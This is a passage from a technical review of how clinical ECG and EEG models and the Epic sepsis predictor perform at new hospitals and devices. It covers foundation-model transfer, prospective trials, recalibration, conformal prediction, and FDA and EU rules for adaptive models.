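| Target task | Labelled training samples | Best other method | Multi-view, pretrained on sleep EEG | Multi-view, no pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epileptic seizures (EEG) | 60 | 92.8 | 93.1 | 92.0 |
| Machine faults | 60 | 75.1 | 86.7 | 87.7 |
| Hand gestures | 320 | 78.7 | 82.0 | 77.3 |
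| Muscle recordings | 122 | 98.1 | 97.7 | 97.2 |

The model's largest lead was on machine faults, but it did slightly better there without pretraining, so the lead must come from the network's design or training method rather than from transfer. On seizures, pretraining added 1.1 points. In a separate comparison, the frequency view alone scored 93.0, so the other two views added almost nothing. Pretraining clearly helped with recognizing hand gestures, which is not a medical diagnosis task. The test set of muscle recordings had only 41 samples, so each sample changes accuracy by 2.4 points.

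These experiments show that the network learns well from few labels. They provide little evidence about how well a model transfers between hospitals without labels, because every target had labels and none was the same diagnostic task at a second hospital.

### ECG foundation models at new sites

The best evidence that a large ECG model can transfer without adaptation comes from Nolin-Lapalme, Sowa and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation models for electrocardiogram interpretation*. They trained two networks to recognise 77 conditions using about a million labelled ECGs from the Montreal Heart Institute. One learned only from those ECGs, while the other was first pretrained, without labels, on 1.9 million ECGs, some of them from MIMIC-IV. They tested both on 881,403 ECGs from elsewhere.

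| AUROC | Montreal | Seven other health systems | Four public collections |
|---|---|---|---|
| All conditions, labelled training only | 0.992 | 0.983 | 0.980 |
| All conditions, pretrained first | 0.990 | 0.983 | 0.981 |
| Heart attack and poor blood supply, pretrained first | 0.980 | 0.954 | 0.863 |

The overall loss is tiny, but the averaging hides larger losses on some conditions. For heart attacks and poor blood supply, AUROC fell by almost 0.12 on the public collections. Nolin-Lapalme and colleagues pool the predictions for all 77 conditions before calculating the overall AUROC, so a model scores higher just by giving common conditions higher probabilities than rare ones. For example, if one condition affects 50% of patients and another affects 1%, a model that gave every patient those two probabilities, without looking at the ECG, would have a pooled AUROC of 0.82.

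Pretraining on unlabelled ECGs did not reduce the drop in performance at new sites for these standard diagnoses, since the two networks scored almost the same. Preprocessing made far more difference, raising AUROC from 0.813 to 0.988 in the UK Biobank and from 0.828 to 0.995 in a Canadian ageing study. The researchers filtered out slow baseline drift and electrical interference where they were strong, and put all voltages on the same scale. They also used one language model to turn written reports from all seven health systems into labels, which removed some of the naming differences that another hospital would face.

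Pretraining on unlabelled data helped when labels were scarce. With 334 training ECGs, a network pretrained this way distinguished two genetic types of long QT syndrome, an inherited heart disorder, with an AUROC of 0.931, compared with 0.850 for the network first trained on the 77 labelled conditions. But the test set had only 127 ECGs.

Other foundation models transferred less well. Nolin-Lapalme and colleagues fine-tuned ECGFounder and ECG-FM to predict atrial fibrillation within five years. In Montreal, these and the two Montreal models all scored between 0.73 and 0.74. On MIMIC-IV, the Montreal models scored 0.715 and 0.711, while ECGFounder and ECG-FM scored only 0.62 and 0.57. ECGFounder had trained on about ten times as many labelled ECGs as the Montreal models, so more labelled training data alone was not enough to prevent its drop in performance.

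Portable devices are a harder test. Coppola, Fiorini and colleagues (2026), in *An ECG foundation model for zero-shot transfer*, fine-tuned seven published foundation models on 12-lead ECGs and applied them unchanged to single-lead recordings. Average AUROC, for which chance is 50%, ranged from 41% to 81% on a handheld recorder and from 48% to 70% on a chest patch. No model exceeded 58% on the patch for premature atrial beats, a type of supraventricular beat.

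Most of these models expect 12 leads and receive zeros in place of the missing ones. Coppola and colleagues built RELAY, a model that represents only the leads actually recorded, and in their comparison this helped more than using a larger network. With 7 million parameters, RELAY scored 87.6% on the handheld recorder and 81.5% on the patch, while a model with 97 million scored 61.2% and 57.2%. RELAY lost about 6 points when they filled its missing leads with zeros.

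Variety in the labelled data may also matter more than quantity. Zvuloni, Gagliardi and colleagues (2025) report in *A multi-source domain fine-tuning framework for deep generalization performance* that fine-tuning on several labelled datasets improved results on unseen datasets in 23 of 24 experiments. Whether a model will transfer is harder to predict from its features alone. *Looking Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports that models whose features reveal which dataset a recording came from tend to separate diagnoses poorly, and names ECG-JEPA as one such model. Yet ECG-JEPA performed best of the seven published models on both devices in Coppola and colleagues' study.

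### EEG foundation models

The evidence for EEG is weaker. *EEG-Bench* (Kastrati, Bürki and colleagues, 2025) compared three foundation models with two simple classifiers that use hand-designed features, on 11 clinical tasks with new patients. A foundation model had the highest balanced accuracy on seven tasks. The best result was 83.8% in detecting abnormal EEGs, compared with 72.2% for the better simple classifier. On sleep stages, the three foundation models scored 17% to 19%, about chance for six classes, while the simple classifiers reached 65% and 67%. The sleep recordings have only three channels, and the foundation models may be unable to use channels they never saw in pretraining.

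One task, diagnosing Parkinson's disease, directly tested performance on an unseen dataset. Two foundation models scored 67.3%, and the better simple classifier scored 65.4%. That classifier had scored only 0.4 points higher, 65.8%, on Parkinson's patients from the datasets it trained on, so a foundation model had little loss to reduce.

In *Benchmarking EEG Foundation Models at Scale*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested 30 newer models on 57 tasks and found that they did better than ordinary networks on most. Larger models were not consistently better, but increasing the pretraining data from 600 to 30,000 hours raised the average score on new people by 4.2 points, or about 0.7 points for each doubling. All the models had learned from labelled recordings in the dataset they were tested on, so the gains apply to new people and not to new hospitals.

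In this benchmark, pretraining helped least when labels were scarce, the opposite of the ECG result. It added 0.4% with 2% of the labels and 8.2% with all of them. One reason may be that even the small samples in the ECG research had more labels, since 1% of the Montreal training data is about 10,000 ECGs. But that doesn't explain the gain in long QT syndrome with 334 ECGs.

In *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks*, Zare (2026) reports a less favourable result from testing five foundation models on 1,187 Korean recordings labelled as normal, mild cognitive impairment or dementia. Zare froze the models and trained only a small classifier on their features. AUROC was between 0.527 and 0.677, compared with 0.734 for simple hand-designed features. In a separate check, one of the models, REVE, scored 0.570 with its pretrained weights and 0.667 with random ones.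 Fine-tuning the whole network might have changed the ranking.

Zare also trained a classifier to tell from each model's features whether a recording came from the Korean dataset or a Western one. It was right every time for all five models, so pretraining had not removed the differences between datasets. Alignment could target the differences that remain, but it might not help, because unlabelled adaptation often made EEG foundation models worse in Lee and colleagues' benchmark.

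### Labels, privacy and overfitting

| Option | Labels from the target | Patient data that has to move | Where it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment during training | None | Source and target recordings have to be available together | It can match the wrong classes |
| Test-time adaptation | None | None | It can learn from its own mistakes |
| Patient-specific classifier | Some beats from every patient | A small set of common beats | It overfits when the patient's sample has few or no rare beats |
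| Fine-tuning on local patients | Dozens of patients or more | None | It overfits, and so can the choice between recipes |
| Foundation model, unchanged | None | None from the target | Nothing corrects a poor fit to local equipment or labels |

Fine-tuning can be better for privacy than alignment, because the hospital receives a finished model and its patients' data never leave. There is still a smaller risk that someone could work out from the model's output whether a particular person's ECG was in the training data. Nolin-Lapalme and colleagues tested this by training a classifier on the model's 77 predictions for each ECG. It could barely tell training ECGs from other Montreal ECGs, with an AUROC below 0.6. The AUROC was above 0.95 when the other ECGs came from MIMIC-IV or the UK Biobank, but there the classifier could succeed just by recognising which dataset an ECG came from.

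Overfitting is the main risk of using few labels, and it depends on how many parameters the hospital estimates from them. Changing a decision threshold or correcting the class proportions requires estimating one or two numbers, whereas full fine-tuning in AutoAdapt adjusts 26.8 million. None of these studies compared such small adjustments with full fine-tuning on the same local patients. Wang and colleagues' main results could not have shown the difference because they are reported as AUROC, which does not change when the threshold moves.

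## Evidence from models in clinical use

Ward staff respond to a model's alarms. A smaller share of those alarms is correct where the condition is rarer, even if AUROC stays the same, as in the earlier example of atrial fibrillation on a ward and in screening.

### How prevalence changes the value of an alarm

Suppose a model has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, which means that it stays silent for 90% of patients without the condition. Among 1,000 patients, it would produce these alarms:

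| Patients with the condition | True alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (10%) | 80 | 90 | 47% |
| 20 (2%) | 16 | 98 | 14% |

With prevalence π, the share of alarms that are right is

$$\frac{\text{sensitivity} \times \pi}{\text{sensitivity} \times \pi + (1 - \text{specificity})(1 - \pi)}$$

To keep 47% of alarms correct at the lower prevalence, the model would need a specificity of 98.2%, or 18 false alarms among 980 healthy patients. A higher threshold could achieve that but would lose some of the 16 true alarms. If the new hospital's equipment also lowers specificity to 80%, false alarms rise to 196 and only 7.5% of alarms are correct.

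### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the body's organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018, Epic Systems, whose record software many US hospitals use, released a model to predict sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospitalisations, 7% of which involved sepsis, and found an AUROC of 0.63. Epic had reported a confidence interval of 0.76 to 0.83 for AUROC from three sites, according to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*.

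*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) cites a sensitivity of 33% in admitted patients at the usual alert thresholds, with 12% of alerts correct. If 7% of patients have sepsis, the model would produce about 190 alerts per 1,000 hospitalisations, detecting 23 cases and missing 47.

Epic disputed the 2021 study, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The disagreement was partly about how to define sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers explains that Epic had defined it by billing codes, which the team considered imprecise. The gap between the two AUROCs therefore reflects both different patients and a different definition of sepsis.

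Later studies confirmed that the model was weak on average. The meta-analysis pooled three studies with a total cohort of 922,754 and found an AUROC of 0.65. It attributes 99.7% of the variation between results to real differences rather than chance, although in a cohort this large even small differences would produce a high percentage. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.83 across external validations, so at worst the model ranked patients no better than chance.

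In 2022 Epic released a second version, which uses boosted trees and lets each hospital fine-tune it on local records. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the first. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems just after each had switched to the second version. To compare the sites, they set the threshold at each one so that the model found 60% of sepsis cases.

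| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Atlanta) | MetroHealth (Cleveland) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold (score out of 100) | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Patients with alerts who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The new version did better than the old one at every site. The old version, which ran silently in the background, had AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.84, and 7% to 14% of its alerts were correct at the same sensitivity. Wong and colleagues suspect that it did worse partly because it used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection, so an alert that depends on the order comes too late to be useful.

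Prevalence alone doesn't explain the differences in the table. Sepsis was rarest at MetroHealth, yet a larger share of alerts was correct at MetroHealth than at Michigan. If the model had had the same specificity at MetroHealth as at Michigan, only 6% of MetroHealth's alerts would have been correct. Length of stay is one likely reason for the difference in specificity. The model updates its score every 15 minutes, and the median patient had 93 scores at Michigan but 11 at MetroHealth, so a Michigan patient had many more chances to trigger a false alarm. Wong and colleagues also point out that patients at Michigan and Oregon had more complex illnesses and tended to develop sepsis later.

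The workload looks heavier when every score above the threshold counts as an alert. At the same thresholds, staff would have had to evaluate 24 to 69 such scores to find one case of sepsis that began within four hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours would reduce the number of alerts, but most of those remaining would still be false.

All four health systems fine-tuned the model on labelled local records before using it, so these figures don't show how well it would work without fine-tuning. The study was also not designed to test whether the alerts saved lives.

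### Prospective studies of ECG models

The evidence for ECG models is stronger because several have been tested in randomised trials. Three of these trials evaluated networks that screen for a low ejection fraction, which means that the left ventricle pumps out too small a share of its blood with each beat. Doctors confirm the diagnosis with an ultrasound scan of the heart. Ahmed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) pooled the results in *Artificial Intelligence‐Enabled Electrocardiogram Screening for Detection of Low Ejection Fraction*.

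| Trial | Participants | What was new to the network | Positive results that a scan confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 22,641 adults | Patients, and probably some of the practices | About 20% |
| Taiwan | 13,631 hospital inpatients | Probably only patients | 34% |
| Nigeria | 1,195 pregnant women and new mothers at six hospitals | Patients, hospitals and one of the devices | Not fully reported |

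Screening led to 36% more new diagnoses than usual care (confidence interval 12% to 64%), or one extra diagnosis for about every 204 people screened. In the two trials where doctors decided who needed a scan, they ordered about as many scans with the network's help as without it. In the American trial, 2.1% of patients received a new diagnosis with screening and 1.6% without (*The emerging role of artificial intelligence enabled electrocardiograms in healthcare*).

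The American trial took place in 45 Mayo Clinic practices, according to *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care*, and Mayo Clinic researchers had developed the network. Tsai, Lin and colleagues (2025), who reported the Taiwanese trial in *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms*, mostly work at one medical centre in Taipei or its medical school. Both trials are therefore weak tests of whether a network works in an unrelated health system.

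The Nigerian trial is a more demanding test, because it added a digital stethoscope to the 12-lead ECG and screened a very different group of patients. But every woman in the screening group had a scan whatever the network predicted, and the scans could have found cases that the network missed, so it is hard to tell how many of the extra diagnoses were due to the network. Ahmed and colleagues rate the certainty of the pooled result as high in their text but low in their table. The low rating is easier to defend, because the doctors knew which patients had an AI result and the three trials differed considerably.

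Heart attacks are the other area with good evidence. In ARISE, a randomised trial, a network flagged ECGs with signs of a fully blocked coronary artery, and patients waited less time for treatment to reopen the artery. *Translational maturity of artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiography varies across cardiovascular diseases* (Chen, Huang and Hou, 2026) reports that the network found 89.5% of these heart attacks, that 89.5% of its alerts were correct, and that its specificity was 99.9%. These figures imply that only about 1% of patients had such a heart attack. The network was practical because its high specificity kept false alarms low even though the condition was rare.

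The same review describes a prospective study that tested a neural network for ruling out heart attacks at several hospitals. At its low-risk threshold, the network had a sensitivity of 99.6%, and 99.1% of the patients it cleared had no heart attack. The second figure would be lower at a hospital where a larger share of patients with chest pain are having a heart attack.

Direct evidence on new devices is sparse. *The emerging role of artificial intelligence enabled electrocardiograms in healthcare* describes an observational study in which a network detected low ejection fraction from a single-lead stethoscope recording with an AUROC of 0.85. That accuracy is high enough to be useful, but the result doesn't show how much accuracy is lost by using one lead instead of 12. All of these studies apparently used fixed networks, so none tested adaptation at the bedside.

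### Safeguards that leave the model unchanged

Local validation is the simplest way for a hospital to protect itself against shift without changing the model's parameters. The hospital tests the model on its own labelled patients before switching on the alarms. The Epic results are good evidence for doing this. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, the model would have found fewer than 60% of Michigan's sepsis cases, and without local labels nobody would have known. Wong and colleagues note that hospitals commonly skip local validation. If a local test includes 100 sepsis cases, a measured sensitivity of 60% has a 95% margin of error of about 10 percentage points. The result can also become out of date when the patients or the equipment change.

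Recalibration corrects the probabilities and leaves the ranking of patients alone. A common version fits two numbers, *a* and *b*, to local outcomes:

$$\log\frac{p'}{1-p'} = a + b\,\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Here *p* is the model's original probability and *p′* the corrected one. If only the prevalence has changed, from 10% to 2% as in the alarm example, *b* is 1 and *a* is −1.69. A predicted risk of 47% then becomes 14%, which is the share of alarms that are right at the new prevalence. If the predictions are too extreme, *b* is below 1. With *b* = 0.72 and *a* = 0, a risk of 80% becomes 73%.

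The correction works only for patients like those whose outcomes were used to fit it. Uddin and colleagues had recalibrated their mortality model on Boston patients, but its calibration slope (the *b* in this formula) still fell to 0.72 in other American hospitals. Fitting *a* alone requires fewer patients, but the estimate is still imprecise when outcomes are rare. With only ten deaths, the true death rate could plausibly be anywhere from half to nearly twice the observed rate.

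Monitoring for drift can check the model's inputs or whether its predictions were correct. Checking inputs requires no labels, and a simple check of missing values would have caught the change of record codes that disabled the models in Nestor and colleagues' study. Detecting a change in what a given signal means for the patient requires checking predictions against outcomes, which is slow. Measuring the share of correct alerts to within 5 percentage points, when the true share is about 20%, takes roughly 250 alerts with known outcomes.

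Alerts also distort the results by changing treatment. Suppose 100 of 500 alerts come before true sepsis, and early treatment prevents 30 of those cases. Only 70 alerts will then count as correct, so the share falls from 20% to 14% although the model has not changed. Alerts can also raise this share. The definition of sepsis in Wong and colleagues' study requires a culture and antibiotics, so an alert that prompts a doctor to order both can help create the label that counts it as correct. They found no change in the rate of sepsis after the switch, which makes a large bias less likely, but they say the general problem has "no standard solution". Running a model silently, so that nobody acts on its scores, would avoid the problem, but the four health systems couldn't do this with both versions because they relied on the alerts for patient care.

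A model abstains when it gives no prediction because it is likely to be wrong, and leaves the case to a clinician. The second Epic model has a rule of this kind. On Epic's advice, Wong and colleagues discarded scores from the first hour of a visit if the patient had no blood count yet, because those scores were unreliable. The rule affected 10% of sepsis cases at Emory and 30% at Michigan. If those cases count as missed, the model detected 42% of all sepsis cases at Michigan instead of 60%. These patients met the criteria for sepsis within an hour of evaluation, so a warning might have added little. Still, the same rule affected a larger share of cases at Michigan, and one reason is probably how quickly each hospital's laboratory returns a blood count.

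Other systems abstain when the model's confidence is low. A developer might choose the cutoff so that 95% of the remaining predictions are correct in the source data. That figure no longer holds under distribution shift, because a model can make wrong predictions with high confidence on kinds of recordings that were not in its training data.

### Prediction sets

Conformal prediction is a more formal way to express doubt. Instead of one class, it gives a set of classes that should contain the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90% of the time. It needs a calibration set of labelled recordings that the model did not train on, and works as follows:

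1. For each calibration recording, take 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct class. A high score means that the right answer surprised the model.
2. Find the value *q* that 90% of these scores do not exceed (small samples need a slightly higher percentage).
3. For a new recording, include every class whose score would be *q* or less.

If *q* is 0.85, every class with a probability of at least 15% goes into the set. If the model assigns an epoch probabilities of 60% for N2, 25% for N1 and 10% for N3, the set is {N1, N2}. In a two-class task, a set that contains both classes is in effect an abstention.

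Like accuracy, the 90% is an average over all recordings, so the sets could reach it while missing every N1 epoch.

The guarantee also requires calibration recordings and new recordings to be exchangeable, which they are if both are random samples from the same patients and equipment. For covariate shift, Chatterjee, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Making Conformal Predictors Robust in Healthcare Settings*, derive how far the coverage (the share of sets that contain the right class) moves from its target:

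$$\text{coverage} - \text{target} = \text{Cov}(w, s)$$

For each kind of recording, *w* is its share of the target data divided by its share of the calibration data, and *s* is its coverage minus the goal. Suppose 80% of calibration recordings are clean, with 95% coverage, and 20% are noisy, with 70% coverage. Average coverage is then 90%. At a hospital where half the recordings are noisy, *w* is 0.625 for clean recordings and 2.5 for noisy ones. The covariance of *w* and *s* is −7.5 points, so coverage drops to 82.5%.

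If *w* were known exactly, weighting the calibration scores by it would restore the guarantee. Chatterjee and colleagues tried to estimate it for two large EEG collections, but the weighted method did no better than the ordinary one, which fell well short of its target. Calibrating each recording on its nearest neighbours in the network's features worked much better, raising coverage by 25 points at a target of 80% while the prediction sets grew only modestly. This method still missed the strictest target, 99%, which matters most in high-risk use, and Chatterjee and colleagues say it may not be suitable for safety-critical applications.

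The paper attributes the ordinary method's failure to differences between patients, but the sizes of its datasets cast doubt on that explanation. The calibration and test sets each contain almost exactly 15% of all segments, which suggests that the data were divided by segment rather than by patient. If the division was random, the two sets would be exchangeable, and the ordinary method should have come within about a percentage point of its target. If the segments were divided by cutting an ordered list, most patients would fall into only one set, and the paper's explanation could be right. The experiment shows that coverage can fail badly on EEG, but the cause will remain unclear until someone repeats it with a clear patient-disjoint split.

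### Rules for models that change

All of these safeguards are designed for a model that stays the same between checks. A model that adapts to each patient changes during that time, and regulators have had to decide how much change to accept without a new review.

In the United States, a manufacturer generally needs a new submission to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Since a law of December 2022, the manufacturer can instead have planned changes approved in advance. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) sets out what such a plan should contain:

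- a list of specific changes, and how each will affect the device;
- a protocol for making and testing them, with the results each one must achieve;
- an assessment of their benefits and risks.

The plan is optional, the FDA explained in its webinar *Final Guidance* (2025). The guidance is not binding, but a change that falls outside an authorised plan or fails the plan's tests will usually need a new submission.

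Some of the changes the FDA lists relate directly to distribution shift. A plan can cover signals from a new make of recording device, or retraining to improve performance in a particular group of patients. It can also cover automatic updates, and updates that differ between hospitals or individual patients. For these, the manufacturer should explain which local conditions justify a change and how often changes will happen, and the FDA suggests limiting how far automatic updates can go. The FDA issued the current version of the guidance in August 2025. According to *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, a summary by the law firm Ballard Spahr, manufacturers still have to specify whether updates are automatic and whether they are local.

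Adaptation to each patient is therefore possible in principle, but methods that adapt without labels fit the scheme poorly. If Tent changes a network during a night's monitoring, nobody can check the new version's sensitivity before it makes its next prediction. The manufacturer would have to validate the updating rule in advance on many labelled patients, including some with rare events and unusual class proportions. It would also have to limit the size of the changes and set a rule for returning to the original model. Few of the studies of adaptation in ECG, EEG or intensive care come close to meeting these requirements.

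Methods that reset the model for each prediction should be easier to get through FDA review. AdaTTT returns to its original weights every time, so if its random choices are fixed, the same record always gives the same result. A manufacturer could reasonably ask the FDA to assess the whole procedure as one unchanging model. A hospital that ran Tent on a model it had bought would be in a weaker regulatory position, because the manufacturer's plan would probably not cover the change.

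The European Union's AI Act takes a similar approach. Article 43, as adopted in 2024, lets a system keep learning after it reaches the market, with no new assessment, if the company specified the changes in advance and documented them at the first assessment. Article 72 requires companies to collect and analyse data on a high-risk system's performance throughout its life. An adaptive ECG monitor would therefore need a description of how it may change and a way to measure how well it works afterwards, which again requires labelled outcomes.

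These duties are not yet in force for medical devices. The EU amended the Act in 2026, and the Council gave its final approval in June (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The rules for high-risk AI in regulated products will apply from 2 August 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). Raposo, in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), argues that the amendment mostly delays the rules and changes little of substance. It may matter more for medical devices than for other products, because one of its aims is to remove double regulation (Wery, *IA : que prévoit l’accord sur la simplification du règlement sur l'intelligence artificielle ?*, 2026), and medical devices already have their own EU law. That law requires manufacturers to monitor their devices after sale, whether or not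 the software adapts.
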